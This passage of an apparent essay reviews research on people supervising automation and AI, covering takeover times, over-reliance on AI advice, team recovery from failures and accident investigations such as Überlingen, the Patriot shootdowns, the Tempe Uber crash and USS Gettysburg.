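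The paper is an argument, and she reports no experiment of her own. Researchers now call the effect she described the out-of-the-loop performance problem: people who take over a task from automation they were supervising do worse than people who were doing the task all along. One cause is lost skill. The other is poor situation awareness, which means not knowing well enough what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Laboratory experiments mainly test situation awareness, because participants have only just learned the task and have no long-held skill to lose.

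### More automation and worse recovery

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The participants' control varied across five levels, from deciding alone to watching the system decide. When the system then failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control had lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness fell mainly because people supervising the system took in information passively.

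Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted the degree as higher if the automation did more of the work within a stage or extended to a later one. The stages resemble Boyd's. A medical system, for example, might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or administer it.

For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and around 0 if there is no consistent pattern. The averages were:

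| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tends to improve performance until it fails, and then makes it worse. Whether it helps overall depends on how often it fails. In a hypothetical example, extra automation cuts errors in normal operation from 5% of tasks to 2%, but raises errors during a failure from 20% to 50%. It then reduces total errors as long as it fails on fewer than about 1 task in 11. If an error during a failure does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the extra automation reduces total harm only if it fails on fewer than about 1 task in 200.

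Onnasch and colleagues found a much sharper trade-off in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The degree of automation correlated at +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. They concluded that people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. The −0.90 is less impressive given that, according to their table, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and Manzey, who both co-wrote the meta-analysis, worked on both experiments.

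A flight experiment gives the recommendation some independent support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer either performed an entire targeting task or found and identified the target but left the pilot to release the weapon. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves.

Another weakness of the meta-analysis is that Onnasch and colleagues ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant, because many of the original papers did not report effect sizes. A small experiment that misses a real effect therefore counts as a tie, and a tau of −0.34 does not measure how large the differences were in seconds or errors.

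The individual results also disagree. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, used a different task, in which participants had to control a changing situation. In the meta-analysis, situation awareness rises with automation in that experiment (tau +0.60) but falls in Endsley and Kiris's (−0.84). Performance after a failure has almost no relation to the degree of automation in the later experiment (+0.03) and a strong negative one in the earlier (−0.84). Endsley worked on both experiments, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from differences between rival laboratories. The task seems to matter a great deal, and an intermediate level of automation is not necessarily the safest.

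### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

One remedy is to make people pay attention. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The car drove itself very reliably, but the driver had to supervise it. After the car had followed another vehicle for 30 minutes, that vehicle swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to brake or steer to avoid.

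The car reminded drivers to supervise, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the figure as "almost 30 per cent" and cites it as an example of people trusting machines too much. Victor and colleagues explain more specifically that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, which is an understanding mismatch. A camera tracking the drivers' eyes, or a sensor in the steering wheel, would therefore have classed them as attentive.

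With only 76 drivers, the true proportion for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. The figure also combines results for the bag and the stationary car, though a driver might reasonably decide that running over a bag is safer than swerving, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a car.

Later experiments at Chalmers University of Technology used the same kind of event, which Pipkorn (2020) illustrates with a garbage bag on a rural-road test track. A hidden person controlled the car to imitate automation. Drivers who were supervising again crashed in notable numbers, but nobody crashed when the car drove itself and prompted the driver to take over before the object appeared. This is encouraging, but a car can only prompt the driver if it detects the problem, and a supervised system is most dangerous when it doesn't.

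Drivers who do react to a hazard may still react late. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, participants either drove themselves or supervised a system that steered and controlled the speed. When a hazard developed, those supervising the system made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision than those driving manually, most of whom acted before they had to.

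Whether supervising drivers look away more is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some studies that reported many more glances off the road when the system was on and others that did not. Workload results also conflict. The Volvo finding does not depend on whether drivers look away more, since those drivers had their eyes on the object.

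### How much warning a driver needs

When a car does ask the driver to take over, the driver may need more time than the car allows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these requests. It distinguishes takeover time, which the driver needs, from the time budget, which the car allows before it reaches the limit of what it can handle. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel past a small angle or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel. Putting a hand on the wheel does not count, because people can do that by reflex before they understand the situation.

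One reviewed source collected 520 takeover times, with averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Another covered 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when busy with a demanding task. Some studies find that older drivers take longer, while others find no difference by age.

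Takeover times are skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a few taking very long, so the mean is a poor guide to how much time to allow. Suppose they follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, with a median of 2.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The mean is then 2.72 seconds, but 1 driver in 20 needs more than 5.5 seconds and 1 in 100 more than 7.7. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 82 metres in the mean takeover time and 164 metres before the slowest 1 in 20 respond.

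Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, so designers cannot rely on a single measured takeover time. With a tight deadline, drivers respond sooner but control the car worse, and some overreact. Extra time improves safety only up to a point. A very early request can look like a false alarm, and a driver who ignores it may be in more danger than one who received it later.

Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over from the automation, though several have found this too short for them to grasp the situation. Liang and colleagues list recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. One study found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. In another, researchers considered 7 seconds too long at 80 kilometres per hour but suitable at 100 to 130. The results differ partly because the researchers judged success by different standards, including collisions, comfort and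 efficiency.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the studies they used for an estimate, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6.00 seconds. With a total of 8.65 seconds, a car on a motorway would have to recognise a problem about 260 metres ahead. The estimate comes from a few dissimilar studies, but it does show that drivers first touch the controls early in a takeover and still have to complete the manoeuvre.

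Some cars on sale give far less warning than the 1.6 seconds in the earlier lane-keeping example. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that their lane control could not handle. One warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Few drivers could respond in that time, so in practice drivers had to notice the problem without a warning.

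### Advice when time is short

People also run short of time when a machine advises them and they make the decision. The effort of checking the advice can cancel out its value. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's. With less time, a person has to drop either the checking or the independent decision.

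How people use AI assistance under time pressure depends partly on the person. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful. How often participants accepted wrong advice was an important predictor of how they used each kind. A display that helps a sceptical user decide quickly may therefore not suit a user who accepts almost all advice.

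*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with accuracy without the chatbot, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which The Straits Times explains as adopting the AI's judgment as one's own.

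The second experiment added a time limit. Correct advice made up for some of the accuracy that participants lost by hurrying, but wrong advice did harm with or without the limit. Extra time alone is therefore unlikely to protect operators from wrong advice. They also need a reason to doubt it and a way to check it.

These participants solved puzzles alone, with little at stake. The percentages may not apply to a control room, where an operator may know from experience which kinds of advice tend to be wrong.

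### A teammate that fails in the middle of a task

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues have studied how whole teams recover, using a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The team has to photograph a series of targets as it flies past them. A navigator plans the route, a pilot sets the altitude and airspeed, and a photographer operates the camera. Each sees only some of the information, so they have to share it by text chat.

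In one experiment, 22 pairs of people worked as navigators and photographers. They believed the pilot was an AI system, but it was a trained experimenter in another room, following a script. This "Wizard of Oz" setup let the researchers make the pilot fail in the same way for every team. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. Every mission after the first included an automation failure and an autonomy failure.

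In an automation failure, part of a display went blank, and the team had to get the missing information from someone who could still see it. In an autonomy failure, the autonomous pilot misunderstood the situation or did not anticipate what a teammate needed. For example, it might leave for the next target before the photographer could take a picture (a timing mismatch) or keep adjusting the altitude for the wrong target (an understanding mismatch). The human teammates had to notice the error and resend it the correct information.

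The researchers sorted messages into two types. "Pushing" means offering information before anyone asks, such as a status report, a suggestion or a plan for the next target. "Pulling" means asking for information, including asking again. They also grouped the teams as high, medium or low performers by their mission scores, their efficiency at the targets and the number of failures they overcame. The average numbers of messages per minute were:

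| Teams | Type | No failure | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High performers | Pushing | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Medium performers | Pushing | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Low performers | Pushing | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| High performers | Pulling | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Medium performers | Pulling | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Low performers | Pulling | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

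All the teams volunteered more information during failures. The high and medium performers volunteered more when the pilot was at fault than when a display was, while the low performers volunteered about the same amount in both cases. The groups sent similar numbers of chat messages overall, so the better teams were not just more talkative.

High-performing teams asked more questions as failures became harder. The researchers had expected them to ask fewer, because earlier work on all-human teams had linked efficiency to offering information without being asked. Teams asked fewer questions and offered more information only in the missions that combined the most severe failures of both types. Asking questions makes sense when a teammate has misunderstood something, since nobody can correct the misunderstanding without finding out what it is.

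Teams that pushed more information performed better, but the experiment does not prove that pushing caused the recoveries. The researchers chose when failures happened, so they can conclude that failures changed how teams communicated, but they did not assign some teams to push information and others not to. The measure may also exaggerate the link, because it divides the number of messages by the time spent on the problem. If two teams each send six messages, the one that recovers in three minutes scores 2.0 per minute and the one that takes four minutes scores 1.5. Training randomly chosen teams to push information would test whether it makes them recover more often.

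The script imitated a synthetic pilot from 2010 with a limited set of messages. A current language model would converse far more fluently, which could make recovery easier or misunderstandings harder to spot.

### A better machine and a worse team

Improving a machine can also cause problems. People learn with experience where a system tends to go wrong, and they check those cases. An update may fix some of the old errors but introduce new ones in cases that users no longer check.

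Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measured this with a quantity they call compatibility:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version is right in 80 cases out of 100, and its user has learned to recognise the other 20 and decides them correctly without it. The team gets all 100 right. The new version is right in 85 cases, but only 68 of them are among the original 80, so its compatibility with the old version is 68/80 = 85%. If the user still relies on the machine for the original 80 cases and decides the other 20 alone, the team gets 68 + 20 = 88 right, which is 12 fewer than before, even though the new version is right in 5 more cases than the old one.

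Bansal and colleagues had online workers judge whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI whose errors followed a pattern the workers could learn. Partway through, an update made the AI more accurate, but when it also introduced errors that conflicted with what workers had learned, the team of worker and AI did worse. The researchers also retrained classifiers on real data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce updates compatible with the earlier models. Penalising new errors during training improved compatibility but sometimes slightly reduced accuracy.

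The experiment was run before chatbots were in general use, and its simulated AI was much simpler than current systems. Workers could learn its weakness in minutes, whereas a language model's weaknesses may have no simple pattern. The loss should also shrink as users notice the new errors, as long as they see the results of their decisions. The experiment shows how an update can harm a team, but not how often updates to products in use do so.

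### Agents that share control with a user

Language-model agents now work on tasks where the user controls part of the system. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on such tasks in technical support for mobile phones, with a second language model playing the user. The agent can look up an account and change its settings, but only the user can do things on the phone itself, such as turning off aeroplane mode. The agent has to work out what is wrong, tell the user what to do and find out whether it worked.

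A solo version of the tasks gave the agent all the controls and removed the user, to separate problem-solving from coordination. Success rates were roughly 20 percentage points higher in this version for the models compared. The agents could fix many of the faults alone but failed when they had to get someone else to carry out part of the repair.

That weakness did not last long, at least on this benchmark. No model scored above 49% on the shared-control phone tasks when they were released in June 2025. OpenAI reported 97% for GPT-5 in August and 98.7% for GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 could score at most 1.3 points higher on a solo version of the tasks, so the original gap had nearly disappeared.

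A high score shows that an agent can guide a cooperative partner, which is necessary for working with people but much easier. It does not show that people and agents now coordinate almost perfectly. The simulated user is another language model, with a short list of possible actions and a written problem to solve. Real customers press the wrong button and say they pressed the right one, or try their own fix while the agent is still explaining.

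### From the laboratory to the job

These experiments can't measure how often teams break down in service, because researchers schedule the failures rather than wait years for natural ones. Each aircraft team met two failures every 40 minutes, and each Volvo driver had one conflict after half an hour. The 28% is the share of drivers who crashed when the conflict occurred. If such conflicts occurred once in 10,000 hours of driving, the same behaviour would produce one crash in about 36,000 hours. Only records from real driving can show how often these conflicts actually occur.

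Experienced crews may behave differently from the students in most of the experiments. Only 3 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments are too few to be sure. In other studies, pilots with around 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups became complacent. Experienced air traffic controllers missed more conflicts when a detection aid failed than when they worked without one.

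Professionals' predictions of their own behavior are not a reliable substitute for observing it. In a simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, every pilot followed a false automated alert to shut down an engine. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine in response to such an alert. Assumptions about how crews will respond to a failure, like those behind the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, therefore need testing with crews who are not told about the failure in advance.

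Controlled experiments also lack real danger, for ethical reasons. Participants in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, and those on a test track may assume that the researchers will keep them safe. This could make them slower to intervene than they would be on a road. They also know somebody is watching, which could make them more careful. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, so designers should not assume that a time measured in one applies to the other.

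Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more experiments of the same type would resolve the conflicting results on automation. They regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones, with behaviour that emerges from the whole and can't be predicted from a general rule about levels of automation. They would rather study people in complex work settings and base design principles on their findings. Their objection applies more strongly to precise predictions than to the basic effect, since drivers on a test track and controllers at a radar screen both have trouble when a machine they trust fails. Designers of a particular control room should still test it with its own operators.

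## What accident investigations show

Unlike experimenters, accident investigators study unplanned failures that happened to trained people in real danger. They reconstruct events from flight recorders, radar data, video, wreckage and interviews, often timing them to the second. An analyst can then compare the human and machine decision loops and look for the interaction point that failed.

### Überlingen, 2002

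On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which works without help from the ground. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange radio signals and warn the crews of traffic. If the danger grows, the units instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

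BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident bureau, reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

| Time (UTC) | Warnings and orders | What the crews did |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | The Tupolev crew have already spent over a minute working out where the other aircraft is |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | The instructor in command tells the pilot flying to descend |
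| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | The Tupolev pilot pushes the nose down, and the Boeing pilot does the same about two seconds later |
| 21:34:59 | | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is ordering a climb. The instructor replies, "He is guiding us down" |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order | The instructor acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster | The Boeing steepens its descent |
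| 21:35:19 | | The Boeing crew tell Zurich that they are in a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster | The copilot points this out, but the Tupolev keeps descending |
| 21:35:32 | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

Either order alone would have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided 1,110 feet below their cruising height, so if only one had descended as it did, it would have passed that far beneath the other. As in the double-control example, the danger came from combining the two corrections.

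The controller ordered the Tupolev crew to descend seven seconds before TCAS issued a command to climb, so they were already starting down when the second order came. The copilot pointed out the conflict within three seconds, and three seconds after that the pilot pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his order, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The copilot had no official function on that flight, and the instructor who overruled him was the pilot in command.

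The controller did not know that his instruction contradicted TCAS. TCAS units sent their advisories to each other and to their own crews, but controllers' screens in 2002 did not show them, so a controller learned of an advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio. The Boeing crew reported theirs 13 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev crew never did. The controller also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but Flight International puts it at about ten o'clock, ahead and to the left.

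The interaction failed in the Tupolev's cockpit, where the crew received conflicting orders from the controller and TCAS and had no clear rule for which to follow, an authority mismatch. The BFU describes the international and national rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the international rules differently. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. This settles who is in control, but the controller still depends on a radio call to learn that a crew is following a TCAS order.

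TCAS could also reverse both orders if one crew did the opposite of what it was told. Here, a reversal would have sent the Boeing up while the Tupolev went on descending. No reversal appears in the BFU's sequence of events. Instead, TCAS strengthened both of its original orders, which made sense only if the Tupolev crew were about to obey. The reversal logic was unreliable when two aircraft climbed or descended together at nearly the same height, as these did. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had already proposed a correction before the accident.

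The BFU also identifies causes on the ground. The Zurich controller was working alone because his managers had for years tolerated one controller resting while the other worked during quiet night shifts. He noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation, regardless of TCAS.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down with missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On 22 March, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet over Kuwait and killed its crew of two. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register,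 2004).

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first of these. The Tornado was returning to base and had just begun to descend. Its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them on their screen. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in accordance with their rules of engagement.

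Each of the three facts behind that decision had an innocent explanation that the crew could not see:

- The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in the world. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to threaten.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Its crew had checked the switches and believed that it was working. A procedure existed for flying without IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.
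- The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The interaction failed at the symbol on the screen. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons. The icon showed the crew what the computer had concluded, but not how weak the evidence was. The crew were in the loop, but they had no independent view of the Tornado, and a person with no other source of information can do little more than approve or delay.

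According to the inquiry, if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training is sensible if the object is a missile, because waiting could get them killed. They were fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss 20 years earlier.

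The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and called its missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. The software had classified one of the two friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. The British summary says that the battery that fired at the Tornado was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters. Neither description means that the battery fired without its operators.

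An automatic protocol suits a heavy missile attack, and the board thought it a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. But there were only nine ballistic missiles to engage, so nearly one in five of the combined eleven targets was a friendly aircraft. When missiles are rare, a classifier can be right about almost every aircraft it tracks and still be wrong about a large share of the objects it labels as missiles. Operators may have learned to trust the missile symbol in training exercises full of missiles, where the label is more often correct.

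The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require different software, displays and training. This alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down lacked information more than control. The board's other recommendations address that problem by fixing IFF and connecting air defence systems to share data on each aircraft. Encrypted IFF had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had found enough support to fix it.

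### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles per hour. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over if necessary.

The car's sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds earlier. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, shows what the software made of her:

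| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
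| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted this. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from the new classification alone. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. From her earlier positions, it could have calculated that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

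At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the situation met the software's definition of an emergency. This started "action suppression", a deliberate one-second delay in which the car did not brake. Uber had introduced the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each of them would also have been dangerous. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

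Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, it would have been going about 18 miles per hour at impact instead of 39. It was doing 43 miles per hour at that point, and Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead. Braking at the software's own limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop, so it would still have hit her if she had not got clear. The impact speed would have been higher than this estimate, because brakes take time to reach full force and the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

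The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, just before the sensors first detected Herzberg. The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. She looked up about 1 second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car relied on the operator in an emergency and the operator relied on the car, an authority mismatch in which neither brakes. The interaction point that failed was the software's alert to the operator, which was missing when the emergency began. An alert at that moment would still have come too late for most drivers, judging by the takeover times that Liang and colleagues reviewed. To be useful, it would have had to come earlier, perhaps at 3.8 seconds before impact, when the software began switching between classifications. Uber would then have had to decide how many false alerts its operators could tolerate.

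The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This is plausible, but some drivers on Volvo's test track looked straight at an object and still hit it, so attention alone might not have been enough.

The board criticized Uber as severely as it did the operator. The company had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its own software was driving, without fully replacing them. It rarely reviewed the video from the cameras that recorded its operators. It had also removed the second employee from its test cars, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that this made the remaining operator's task harder and removed a safeguard. It also found that Uber had not done enough about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that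 usually works. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have detected Herzberg in time and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, but this was the company's claim about its own product.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

As in 2003, a crew trusted a combat system's picture and fired on friendly aircraft in December 2024. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A minute later, a second missile from the Gettysburg passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18F. The Navy released its investigation, with redactions, in December 2025.

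The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the shootdown in detail. The ships had been under attack from Houthi drones and cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the Navy jets for more missiles. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed intermittently during the voyage, sometimes showing out-of-date information. The people on watch did not know that it was not working. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had also dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

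As with the Tornado, no friendly reply appeared on the screen. The interaction failed at the IFF display, which did not reliably show whether the system was working, so the crew could not tell a missing reply from a broken system. Other crew members had noticed the fault, but the people about to rely on the system did not learn of it.

The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had missed the planning for the 21 December air strikes on the Houthis. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, but placed most of the blame on the captain. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

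U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: too little training together, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention the IFF or the data link. Yet one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting the Aegis combat system that such ships use. Anyone who read only the summary would conclude that the equipment had worked and that the failures were all human.

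### "Human error" and the moral crumple zone

Linking an accident to human error does not mean that replacing the person would have prevented it, or that the person's action is the easiest thing to change. In testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe crash, the NTSB said that most road deaths "can be directly linked to human error". Official bodies often make statements like this, and they are usually true in the narrow sense that someone could have acted differently in almost any accident. At Überlingen, however, a clear rule about TCAS or better reversal logic might have prevented the collision with the same people at the controls and on the radio.

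The verdict also depends on how the report arranges its causes. The NTSB named the Tempe operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors. The BFU instead divided the causes of the Überlingen collision into immediate and systemic ones, listing the gaps in the rules and the night staffing alongside the actions of the controller and crew. In the Tornado case, Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister responsible, told Parliament in 2004 that "no single cause was to blame" and named the Tornado's own IFF among the factors. All three arrangements can fit the same facts, but a newspaper reader will probably remember whichever cause comes first.

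In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes one way such verdicts go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control over the machine, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light misled the operators about whether a valve had closed.

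The Tempe case partly fits Elish's description. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had assigned her to watch a mostly reliable machine alone, a job Bainbridge would have recognised as nearly impossible to do well, and had seldom checked whether she was doing it. But the operator could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering, so she had more control than Elish's term suggests. The NTSB also found that neither fatigue nor inexperience had played a part.

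The Patriot crew fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. They were obvious candidates for blame because they made the final decision with far less usable information than the Tempe operator had through her windscreen. But the British inquiry found that they had followed their rules, and it criticised the rules rather than making the crew a scapegoat. The moral crumple zone is therefore a warning about what can happen after an accident, but it does not reliably describe what official inquiries do.

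Even if Elish is right, operators can still bear responsibility. A person who streams a television programme during a monotonous task can be at fault even if the company was wrong to leave them alone with it, and neither party's blame reduces the other's. The Navy's investigators made this argument about the Gettysburg's captain. They accepted that his equipment was deficient and his crew poorly prepared, but held that he could have understood and mitigated both problems. If commanders could cite every known fault as an excuse, they would have less reason to find out about faults before firing.

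To prevent the next accident, it helps to ask whether another properly trained person in the same position would have done much the same. For the Tornado shootdown, the answer is probably yes, since the Patriot crew followed their training and rules, so replacing them would have changed little. The answer is less clear for the Tempe crash. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which suggests that many operators would have looked away at some point, though perhaps not to watch a television programme. Discipline may deter operators from watching television, but the complacency would remain. Uber's later decision to bring back the second employee and monitor operators in real time does more to address it.

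### Hindsight and missing denominators

Accident reports are the best evidence available of how real teams break down, but investigators write them knowing the outcome. Readers of the Tempe table know that the "unknown object" is a woman crossing the road, so the changing classifications look like an obvious warning. An engineer watching the same output live would have seen many objects change classification, nearly all of them harmless. Similarly, the signs of a friendly aircraft in the Gettysburg's control room are easier to pick out from a list than they were during a missile attack.

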